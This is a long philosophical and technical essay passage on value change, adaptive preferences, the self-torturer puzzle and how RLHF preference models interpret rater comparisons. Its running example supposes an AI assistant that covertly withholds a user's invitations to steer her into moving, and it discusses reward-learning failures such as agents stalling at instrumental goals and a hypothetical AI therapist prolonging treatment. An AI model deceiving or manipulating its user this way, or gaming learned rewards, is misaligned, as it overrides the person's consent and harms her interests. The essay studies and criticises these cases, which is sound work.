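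Harman rejects the second premise, which she calls Reflection for Desires. The premise is appealing because it resembles a principle about beliefs. If you know that you will reasonably believe something tomorrow, when you will be at least as well informed, you may as well believe it today, because beliefs aim at the truth, which will be the same tomorrow. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom you love, which can change. The girl does not yet have a child to love, so the preference that will be reasonable for her later is not reasonable now.

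In Harman's other main example, which is more controversial, parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the deaf adult their child will become. Many deaf people reject Harman's view that the parents should choose the implant, and she admits that it is controversial. But one counterexample is enough to refute the second premise, and the teenager's case is one.

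A simpler objection is that the girl will be glad whichever she chooses, as Mara would be, so the argument supports both options. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong, but thinks someone could still reply, mistakenly, that either choice would then be reasonable.

Asking which choice would make someone more glad doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and whose whole family would be considerably worse off with a fifth child. If she had one anyway, she would be intensely glad of it, because love is a stronger feeling than satisfaction at having been prudent. That doesn't make having the child a good idea. Similarly, the covert route's higher later score (9, against 7 for the open route) is no reason to prefer it.

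Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is the better one. She would be glad she had worked on her paper because that was the better option. The evidence fails when the gladness would have some other source. Her examples include misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. If Mara never learns what the assistant did, her 9 rests on misleading evidence. If she learns and still gives it a 9, she has probably grown attached to people in the new city or no longer identifies with the woman who would have stayed.

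Attachment could also distort the testimony that seemed to answer Paul's argument from ignorance. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they may be reporting only that they are glad their own children exist.

R. Jay Wallace reaches a related conclusion in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that a mother who affirms her child's existence unconditionally is committed to affirming whatever made it possible, including her decision to conceive too young. She cannot regret that decision on balance, but she still should not have made it, because whether she should have depends on the reasons she had at the time. Wallace contrasts this with Bernard Williams's example of a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in Tahiti. Williams thought that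 success might justify the painter's choice in retrospect. For Wallace, success can give the painter a life he cannot regret, but it doesn't justify what he did to his family.

Wallace's claim about commitment is debatable. Someone whose grandparents met as refugees can love her family without affirming the war that brought them together. But his distinction between affirming something and justifying it is useful even if he overstates how much people must affirm. Suppose Mara has a daughter in the new city. She might be unable to wish that the assistant had passed those invitations on to her. She could still believe that it wronged her, and replace it, without contradicting herself.

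### Approval that the change produces

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which form when people's wants shift to fit what is available to them, without their noticing or intending it. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted adaptive preference formation with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

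The covert route works in much the same way. The assistant puts Mara's old life out of reach and she comes to value it less, so her score for it falls from 6 to 4. Adaptation can also undermine consent people give before an event. Enoch (2020) discusses adaptive preferences in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* as part of an attempt to explain how consent can be extremely important yet often suspicious. Mara's agreement to look at flats is suspicious both because of adaptation and because the assistant misled her.

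In Harman's explanation, the young mother reasonably prefers the life she has and isn't mistaken about anything, unlike the fox, who is wrong about the grapes. But in both cases, as with the vampires, approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because it would exist whether or not the change was good.

People's approval after a change can be weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose that assistants covertly change 200 people, that the change is good for 100 of them and bad for the other 100, and that 95 of the first group and 90 of the second are glad afterwards. The chance that a glad person's change was good is then 95 in 185, or 51%, barely above the initial 50%. If only 20 of the second group were glad, the chance would be 95 in 115, or 83%. Approval is therefore informative only to the extent that people would withhold it after a bad change.

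One objection is that education and recovery also cause people to approve of them afterward. People who learned to read at school are glad they did, and former drinkers are often glad they stopped. If such approval counts for so little, it may seem impossible to defend teaching a child or treating an addict.

But later approval is only part of the case for education and recovery. Someone who can't read already wants to understand the letters she receives, and many drinkers wanted to stop long before they managed it. People also tend to keep approving of these changes after learning fully how they came about. A decent education gives pupils the means to criticise it, and some do. This makes the approval of the others more informative, as in the second calculation. Indoctrination works partly by making such criticism less likely.

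These checks sometimes give different results. A child can't consent to her schooling, and a strict religious upbringing might pass some checks and fail others. Compulsory addiction treatment is also hard to defend by pointing to a patient's wish to stop if she had no such wish.

In Mara's case, the checks give different results for the destination and the path. She rated the new life 10 before anyone had changed her, so her later contentment with it has independent support. Her later tolerance of the covert route has no such support, because her penalty for that route fell from 8 to 1 only because she went through it. An assistant could reasonably take her happiness a year later as some evidence that she was right about the city, but it should not take it as evidence that she was wrong about the route.

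Elster suggested another check. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing options come back, while preferences formed by trying both options tend to last. Someone could tell Mara everything, put her back in touch with her friends and offer to pay for her return. If she went home, that would show her contentment had depended on having nowhere else to go. If she stayed, that would be better evidence for the city, though new attachments might also keep her there.

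### Ammann on legitimate value change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on AI alignment, Nora Ammann asks which ways of changing people's values are acceptable. Ammann borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures by which institutions gain and use power. Likewise, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. This avoids judging the change by values that are themselves changing.

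Ammann proposes judging such changes by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. In one example, a man who finds jazz boring suspects he is missing something and keeps listening until he loves it, much like Callard's wine drinker. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, and most people would object only to how Elsa acquired hers.

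A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the system may serve the company's profits more than Finley's interests, but Finley could stop watching far more easily than Elsa could resist the cult. Mara's open route does well on the same criterion. The covert route is worse than the cult in one respect, because Elsa knew she had joined something.

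*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a workshop talk, warns that AI systems may cause value change illegitimately or prevent legitimate value change. Tomašev and colleagues have a similar worry about the second risk. Ammann argues that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from developing new values would violate their freedom, and that AI systems could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

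The mechanism Ammann describes draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people express a value as a number, such as a grade or a daily step count, they pay more attention to what the number measures and notice less of what it leaves out, so they are less likely to discover that they care about something else. A manager reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and rethink what the job requires, while a system that sorts applicants by the existing criteria will pass over that candidate. An assistant that chose all of Mara's activities to suit her present scores could narrow her life in this way without ever lying to her. Ammann accepts that numbers are often worth using and does not claim that they always have this effect.

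One reader pointed out that antidepressants can change what people value, which seems fine if they take them voluntarily. But someone might volunteer without knowing that the drug will cause schizophrenia in her case, so self-determination seems to need something like the information requirement for consent. The same reader described a pill that comes with $1 million and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer, and so more willing to take the next one. A series of voluntary decisions then leads to an appalling result. The person could bind herself beforehand to stop after one pill, but her later self might disagree, as in the dispute over Ulysses contracts.

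Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might endorse such a change now, and might still endorse it if she knew much more, even though she couldn't correct it once it had begun. Ammann saw the appeal of this example but doubted that each person has a single better-informed version, or that anyone could find out what that version would accept. Ammann also conceded that the criterion rules out some good changes. For example, it would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Ammann accepts this drawback because giving up on legitimacy seems to risk much worse outcomes.

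A third objection was that people's most basic values should never change. On this view, what Ammann calls value change affects only lesser values, and the basic ones include views about how the lesser ones may change. This may describe Mara's objection to the covert route more neatly, but someone would still have to work out which changes her basic values allow.

It is also unclear how much self-determination anyone has. One reader suggested that employers instil much of people's desire for professional success, and Ammann agreed that nobody fully escapes the influence of the ideas around them. The criterion can rank the man who sought out jazz above Elsa, but it doesn't settle where to draw a line between them. Ammann presents it as a starting point and hopes to test it on parenting and education, where adults shape children's values long before they can direct the process themselves.

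## Approving every step and rejecting the destination

If an assistant must ask before every step, people can keep it off paths they reject, but it may still lead them to a destination they would have rejected. That rule would have kept Mara's assistant off the covert route, because she would have refused the first time it proposed to hold back an invitation. Now suppose it asks her openly, every week, whether to decline one dinner so that she has an evening free to look at flats. One dinner hardly matters, so she may sensibly agree each time, and find after a year that her friends have stopped inviting her, an outcome she would have rejected.

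### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn gave this problem its sharpest form in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), which imagines a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try any settings he likes, and then the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or turn it up by one. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up, but he can never turn it down.

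At every setting he seems to have a good reason to go on, since he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. After 1,000 weeks, a little over 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up the dial, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. These circular preferences violate standard theories of rational choice.

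Nobody has deceived him, he knows how the device works, and he can stop any week, so each of his 1,000 agreements looks like valid consent. Almost everyone thinks he should take some of the money and stop before the pain gets bad. Philosophers disagree about what makes it rational to stop at any particular setting when moving to the next one looks like a good bargain.

Quinn's own answer is that the man should decide at the start where to stop, say at 300, and keep to that decision when he gets there. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan still binds the man if he correctly foresaw all the facts when he made it, including what he would prefer on reaching 300. The drawback is that he must turn down $10,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel, even though he could just as well have chosen 299.

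A more serious objection comes from White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. Suppose the man makes no plan, assumes he will stop in time, and goes all the way to 1000. He has clearly gone wrong, even though he has broken no plan. His failure to plan doesn't explain the mistake, because someone else who never planned might happen to stop at a sensible point and avoid the main error. White proposes judging the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one.

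Another answer is that he may stop at any tolerable setting, without a plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, treat a fairly pain-free life as a vague project, like writing a good book. An author has to spend many days writing, but no particular day is essential. Likewise, the man has to refuse at some point, but not at any particular setting. If he never refuses, his conduct as a whole is irrational even though no single choice was. This explains why he may stop, but it doesn't help him decide where, and anyone checking his choices one by one would find no error.

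In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that this solution fails if the puzzle is only a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing all of them does. If the self-torturer's case works the same way, it reveals a problem with vague terms and gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

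### Are the steps really improvements?

The remaining answer is that some of the steps make him worse off. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that adjacent settings can't all feel the same. If 0 is painless and each setting feels exactly like the one before, then 1000 is painless too. They compare the man to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases don't change the reading, but one of them must switch it from 0 to 1. He might similarly report "slight pain" 96.3% of the time at one setting and 96% of the time at the next, a difference too small to notice in a single comparison.

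Suppose, for illustration, that each $10,000 is worth 1 point and that a lifetime of pain at setting n subtracts n²/500 points.

| Setting | Money | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | −20 | 80 |
| 250 | 250 | −125 | 125 |
| 300 | 300 | −180 | 120 |
| 400 | 400 | −320 | 80 |
| 500 | 500 | −500 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |

The best setting is 250. The next step adds 1 point of money and 1.002 points of pain, so he loses 0.002 points, and he loses more on later steps. Under any formula, if 1,000 steps leave him 1,000 points worse off, he loses an average of one point per step, so at least one step must have been a mistake.

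Voorhoeve and Binmore explain why he would miss this. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore it and choose based on the other. The man therefore ignores the pain 1,000 times and notices only the money. They suggest that he compare each setting with 0 instead. For example, he might need $60,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 11, but be willing to pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749. Setting 11 is then the better of the two. This solution requires him to give up some comparisons between neighbouring settings that still seem right to him.

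Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels at the moment, in which case differences in frequency don't matter. That seems a poor description of someone who will wear the device for the rest of his life. In their other, stronger reply, each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Every decision to smoke then offers the same pleasure for the same risk, so there is no tipping point like setting 250. Someone who judged each cigarette separately would have to accept all of them or none, although many smokers think a few are worth the risk and a lifetime of them isn't.

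A series of reasonable decisions can also go wrong when the options differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the story of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and sparing Isaac are too different to compare, Abraham can reasonably set out and then reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But then he has put Isaac through the journey for nothing, and it would have been better to spare him at home.

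For the self-torturer himself, the most convincing view is that some steps make him worse off, which suggests asking him about bigger steps as a practical remedy. At 300, he can use his weekly trial to compare that setting with 400, which would give him 100 more points of money but 140 more points of pain. He can feel that difference, so he can refuse to move up.

### Steps that change the person taking them

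The self-torturer's tastes stay the same throughout. In other cases, each step changes what the person wants, so she judges the next step by slightly different tastes. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studies such cases in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). He calls a series of situations an improving sequence if the person prefers each situation to the one before it, judging by the tastes that the earlier situation gave her.

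An improving sequence could lead back to its starting point, in which case "improvement" would mean very little. Von Weizsäcker rules this out by requiring that preferences be adaptive. By this he means that people tend to value what they have more than they would if they had something else, whereas Elster used the term for a suspect process. Formally, if someone whose tastes come from x prefers y to x, she must still prefer y to x once her tastes come from y. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after moving there.

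This condition isn't enough by itself. For bundles of goods, his theorem also requires that preferences vary continuously and satisfy a technical regularity condition, and that more of every good is better. He also gives a simpler condition that is sufficient on its own. If scores given under different tastes are comparable, and each situation gets its highest score from the tastes it produces, no improving sequence can return to its starting point.

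Suppose Ines lives in a city and might move to a town or a farm. Each row below gives her scores under one set of tastes.

| Tastes formed in | City | Town | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Town | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Farm | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Each column's highest score comes from the tastes that living in that place produces, so the simpler condition holds. Ines moves from the city to the town because she scores the city 5 and the town 6. Once she has adapted to the town, she scores it 7 and the farm 8, so she moves to the farm, which she scores 9 after adapting again. Her score for her current home, once she has adapted to it, rises from 5 to 7 to 9. Because every improving step raises this score, no series of improving steps can take her back to the city.

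Her tastes could also change like this:

| Tastes formed in | City | Town | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Town | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Farm | 3 | 1 | 2 |

She now prefers the town when she lives in the city, the farm when she lives in the town, and the city when she lives on the farm. These preferences are adaptive by the formal definition, because she never regrets a move. But they break the simpler condition, because she gives the city its highest score when she lives on the farm. Even if she lost half a point with each move, she would make all three and end up back in the city, 1.5 points worse off.

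Even without circles, a series of approved steps can lead a person somewhere she would have rejected at the start. In the first table, Ines would refuse to move straight from the city to the farm, because her city tastes score the farm 4 and the city 5, but she gets there in two steps that she approves. Von Weizsäcker sees this as a possible argument for the farm, because improvements can take her there but not back. He makes what he considers a rather weak assumption, that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even when they know their tastes will change on the way.

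The condition seems stronger than that. If Ines knew that moving to the town would lead her to the farm, she could reasonably stay in the city, just as Parfit's young nobleman tried to protect his ideals from his older self. The condition also needs scores that are comparable across different tastes, a difficulty it shares with Pettigrew's weighted average.

### Imagining the path instead

Another approach replaces the real path with an imagined course of learning and reflection. According to ideal-adviser theories in philosophy, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. She doesn't have to live through the changes herself, and the judgement comes from a version of her who has seen all the options.

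*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind for AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not help him. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want in this deeper sense. He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together.

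Yudkowsky identified several ways in which this could go wrong. Spread is unpredictability in what someone would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. In all three cases, he wanted the AI to be slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no". If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand today, that is a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. In the same document, he was reconsidering whether such rules belonged in the initial design.

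An imagined path still has steps, and they must come in some order. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that an ideal adviser would need to know from the inside what each possible life is like. If she lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who remembered a hundred worldly lives could not experience an Amish life as a person who had known nothing else would. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at once at the end, her verdict would depend on how she happened to react to them.

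Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that what people take from information depends on their character and on how and in what order they receive it. There may therefore be no single fully informed version of a person. A version changed enough to take in all the information might also be so unlike the original person that she would have no reason to defer to it.

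The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops these worries in his essay *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing today, but after reading the novel he would say it had opened his eyes. Being fully informed seems to include having read the novel, but the idea of full information gives us no way to tell which description is right. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the process that produced him doesn't help either, because a brainwashed person could easily approve.

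Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better thought of as possible advisers than as authorities. He can consult them and admire some of them, but he still has to decide which to trust. This stance is reasonable for a person thinking about his own life, but less helpful to the designer of an assistant, who would be deciding for Mara which of her advisers to trust.

### Counting only what the good orders agree on

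The best reply to the problem of order is to count only the conclusions that every good order of reflection reaches. Yudkowsky's proposal already includes a version of this, since it has the AI act where the extrapolation converges and leave options open elsewhere. Carlsmith also accepts that his idealised selves may agree on a good deal. For example, hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, though they might disagree about much else.

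Suppose one imagined Mara learns all the facts about the new city without living there, and another lives there first. The first scores the open route 7, staying 6 and the covert route 2. The second scores them 7, 4 and 9. Both prefer the open route to staying, so the assistant can recommend it. They disagree about whether the covert route is better than either alternative, so the assistant can't rank it by agreement alone. If the assistant also gives extra weight to objections, as Yudkowsky suggests, the first Mara's objection is enough to rule out the covert route.

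This reply has its own problems. Someone still has to decide which orders are good, and each added order can only reduce the agreement. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a procedure that might change those convictions. Even so, an assistant that acts only on shared conclusions doesn't have to pretend that one order is correct, and where there is no agreement it can leave the choice to the person.

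### What approval of each step secures

An assistant that describes each step honestly and gets the person's approval before taking it won't do anything the person objects to at the time. This rules out the covert route without requiring a theory of what Mara would want after ideal reflection, and it preserves her right to stop midway. The self-torturer's case doesn't justify giving up these protections.

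But approving each step doesn't amount to approving the total, and whoever chooses the steps has considerable power. Ines would refuse the farm if an assistant offered it directly, but if offered the town first, she would accept the town and then the farm. An assistant could end up dividing large changes into small ones without intending to, just from having learned which offers people accept.

Requiring Ines to approve the destination in advance would prevent that, but it would also block changes that people are glad to discover for themselves, such as coming to love music they once found boring. A better rule is to ask for her approval of each step and to tell her, before the early steps, where they tend to lead. Ines would then hear that people who move to the town often end up on farms, and she might still go, knowing the risk.

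## What RLHF comparisons record about paths and destinations

People who approve a step or compare two steps often have in mind where those steps lead. This causes trouble for RLHF, in which a rater sees two segments (short stretches of a path) and picks one. She may have liked what happened in that segment or where it was heading, but the usual method assumes that only what happened in the segment counts.

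### Three ways to score a segment

Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. It gives each transition a reward and adds up the rewards in each segment. If the sums for segments A and B are R(A) and R(B), the probability that the rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

The probability is a logistic function of the difference between the sums. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

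The sum leaves out whatever happens after the segment ends, which can produce odd results. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare a segment that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall with one in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Summed reward favours the first segment because that car has lost nothing so far, while the second has lost a little. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

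They propose that people judge segments by regret instead:

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

V* is the value of a state under the best policy. Regret therefore measures how far the segment fell short of the best possible from its starting point. The same logistic formula applies, with lower regret making a segment more likely to be preferred. The segment with the car heading for the wall has high regret because its final state has a very low value.

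The bootstrapped return, which Marklund and colleagues use, is closely related to regret. It is the sum of rewards plus the value of the final state, but it leaves out the value of the starting state. If two segments begin in the same state, the starting value is the same for both, so regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices.

We can compare the three scores on Mara's first month of each route. The open month, when she packs and says goodbye, has its usual reward of −3, and the covert month has a reward of −8. Both lead to a life worth 10. Staying can also be split into two transitions, an ordinary month worth 0 and then her old life, worth 6. The best policy is to take the open route, so V*(start) is 7.

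| First month | Summed reward | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open route | −3 | 7 | 0 |
| Staying | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Covert route | −8 | 2 | 5 |

If Mara judged by summed reward, she would pick the ordinary month over the packing 95% of the time. But she wants to move, and if she judges by regret, she picks the packing 73% of the time. A learner that counts only summed reward can explain this only by inferring that packing and saying goodbye are worth 1 point more to her than an ordinary month, when they are worth 3 points less. It wrongly infers that she likes the process of moving, and its 4-point error equals the difference in value between the two lives ahead of her.

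When Mara compares the two routes, she picks the open month over the covert one 99% of the time, and the learner correctly infers a gap of 5 points. Both months start in the same state and lead to the same life, so the values cancel out. Comparisons like this measure a path preference accurately even when the learner uses the wrong model, provided the rater can see what the assistant did.

The learner still gets a distorted result from comparisons with staying. Relative to an ordinary month, it scores the covert month at −4 instead of −8, because the appeal of the new city offsets half of Mara's objection. If the new life were worth 15 instead of 10, the learner would score the covert month at +1 and infer that Mara enjoys having her invitations withheld. The more attractive a destination is, the more favorably such a learner will score the means of getting there.

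### What people judged in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which score better fits real choices by recruiting people online to judge drives in a simple game, where a delivery van moves around a 10 by 10 grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. A roadblock costs another $1, and a coin earns $1. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. Removing people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

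Test loss measures how well each model predicted these choices. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answer people chose. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Summed reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret had 0.57, which means that summed reward typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

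In a second, more informative test, the researchers took pairs of drives with the same difference in summed reward and checked whether people still favoured the drive that left the van in a better position. They did, with a correlation of about 0.3, so people were counting where a drive led as well as the reward collected along the way.

The regret model also produced a near-optimal driver more often than the summed-reward model when trained on small batches of the human comparisons. With about 180 comparisons or more, both always produced one. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them that model produced drivers that did worse than moving at random.

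Part of the reason is that comparisons based on summed reward can leave the right behaviour undetermined. Suppose the van loses 1 point for each move, so it should reach its destination quickly. If the learner adds 2 points to the reward for every move, the van gains 1 point per move and should avoid arriving for as long as possible. Yet both sets of rewards predict the same choices between segments of equal length, because the change adds the same number of points to each segment. Knox and colleagues prove that if raters judge by regret instead, a learner with unlimited comparisons always finds rewards that lead to the right behaviour.

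Regret also treats luck differently. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10 points, and declining it gives 0. Raters who compare outcomes without error will prefer a win to nothing and nothing to a loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. For games of chance, the researchers therefore define regret by the expected result of the decision, so taking the gamble has the same regret whether it wins or loses.

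The study's participants were told how many dollars each event was worth and asked to maximise the total, so they had no reason to object to a route for its own sake, as Mara does. The results therefore show that people look ahead when they compare segments, but not how they weigh objectionable means. All three scores also add up rewards, so they can't capture objections to combinations of steps unless the states record the relevant past.

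### Mistaking value for reward

Mara's case suggests that a learner can mistake the appeal of a destination for enjoyment of the journey. Marklund and colleagues prove that this mistake can be total. They assume that people choose by bootstrapped return while the learner assumes they choose by summed reward, that every comparison is between two single transitions from the same state, and that these comparisons link all the states together. With enough data, the learned rewards then differ from the true values of the states only by a constant. The learner has found what each state is worth as a step toward something else, but treats this as what the state is worth in itself.

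In the proof, each reward depends only on the state where the transition starts. Both transitions start in the same state, so their rewards cancel out, and the options differ only in the value of the states they lead to. The learner has no term for value, so it can only fit people's choices by giving those states rewards that differ by the same amount.

Their example of the damage has three states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The common state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it has only a small chance of success. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but the agent has to pass through it to reach the terminal goal, which has a large reward. At the instrumental goal, the agent can either stay or move on. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

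Suppose the terminal goal is worth 25 points and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of ten steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns an average of 0 − 1 + 25 = 24 points every 12 steps, or 2 points per step, which is the highest possible average.

The instrumental goal has a high value because it is ten steps ahead of the common state, and ten steps are worth 20 points at this rate. The terminal goal is one step further on and comes after the unpleasant step, so it is worth 20 + 2 + 1 = 23 points more than the common state. The learner incorrectly treats these values as rewards.

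| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 20 |
| Terminal goal | 25 | 23 |

An agent trained on the learned rewards averages (20 + 23) ÷ 12, or about 3.6 points per step, if it keeps moving, but it gets 20 points per step if it stays at the instrumental goal. It therefore stays there forever, and the person who wanted it to reach the terminal goal loses a point on every step, the worst result the example allows.

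Even a partial mistake can make the agent get stuck. If the learned reward is a weighted average of true reward and value, this happens in this example once value has a weight of more than about 15%. Marklund and colleagues show that the threshold can be arbitrarily small if the final reward is large enough and the chance to earn it is rare enough.

The same choices would cause no harm if they were interpreted correctly. Regret is the negative of the reward, corrected for the change in value between the start and end of a segment. This correction is a difference of potentials, and Ng, Harada and Russell showed that such corrections never change which policies are best. In the example, staying at the instrumental goal has a regret of 3 per step, because the agent loses 1 point and gives up the 2 points it could have averaged. In practice the learner only approximates regret, and Marklund and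 colleagues cite later experiments by Knox and others in which agents performed poorly when they treated such approximations as rewards.

Something similar has happened in real training. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on learned rewards in a 2018 study climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, another agent should have jumped up to catch a suspect hiding in a window, but it moved back and forth beneath the window instead. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns that good sessions include resisting a compulsion for a minute, and it keeps asking for one minute because a cured patient would leave.

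Getting ready to move has the same structure for Mara. She dislikes it and accepts it only for what follows, and an assistant could easily prolong it with another list of flats or another farewell dinner. It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their three-state example, and they expect that real learned rewards rarely fit their definition exactly.

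One remedy is to show raters whole paths. No reward remains after a complete path ends, so the value of the final state is 0. If both paths also start in the same state, regret and summed reward predict the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask raters to compare full trajectories partly to limit errors from a wrong model of the rater. Their method starts with a reward function written by a person and uses the comparisons to correct it, mainly where it scores bad behaviour too highly. However, long paths are hard to compare. A rater might have to watch two drives that each last several hours, and Mara's move takes months.

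### Changing the question

Another remedy is to get raters to judge by whichever score the learner assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they steered towards summed reward or regret.

The first experiment displayed each segment's summed reward or regret next to it while people chose. This wouldn't work outside a study, because it requires knowing the true rewards, but it showed how much people's choices could be influenced. The second experiment taught people to calculate one of the scores and had them practice using it. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The group steered towards summed reward saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The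 remaining group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to direct attention to regret. A follow-up to the second experiment trained people on the delivery game and then had them compare segments from a different game, about a spaceship.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
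| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, tested it in another | 10 | Significant | No clear shift |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired participants, who also reported more difficulty concentrating. But the control group's preferences in that experiment already matched regret more closely than the others' preferences matched summed reward after training, so there was less room to shift preferences toward regret.

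A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to judge paths by their results, including where the van ended up. The question didn't significantly increase their tendency to do so, but it significantly shifted them towards judging by regret, which the researchers hadn't intended.

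Designers should therefore test a question before relying on it, since its effect can't be predicted from its wording. The groups also had only nine people each. The main tests compared individual answers, and each person gave dozens, so the results are weak evidence about raters in general. Closer agreement with a model also didn't always help. People trained to use summed reward followed it more closely, but the learner got worse results from their answers. The researchers' explanation was that summed reward can leave the right answer undetermined.

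A small change in wording can alter what a comparison records. If Mara were asked about immediate outcomes, she would have some reason to pick the ordinary month over the packing. A learner that assumed her choice reflected summed reward would then correctly infer how much she dislikes the upheaval, but it would learn nothing about the life she wants. If she were asked about decision-making instead, she would pick the packing, and the same learner would be wrong about the upheaval. Neither answer would show whether there is anything the assistant must not do along the way.

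### What raters expect of the system

Regret assumes that everything after the segment goes as well as it could, but raters may not expect that. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's choice depends on how well she thinks the car drives.

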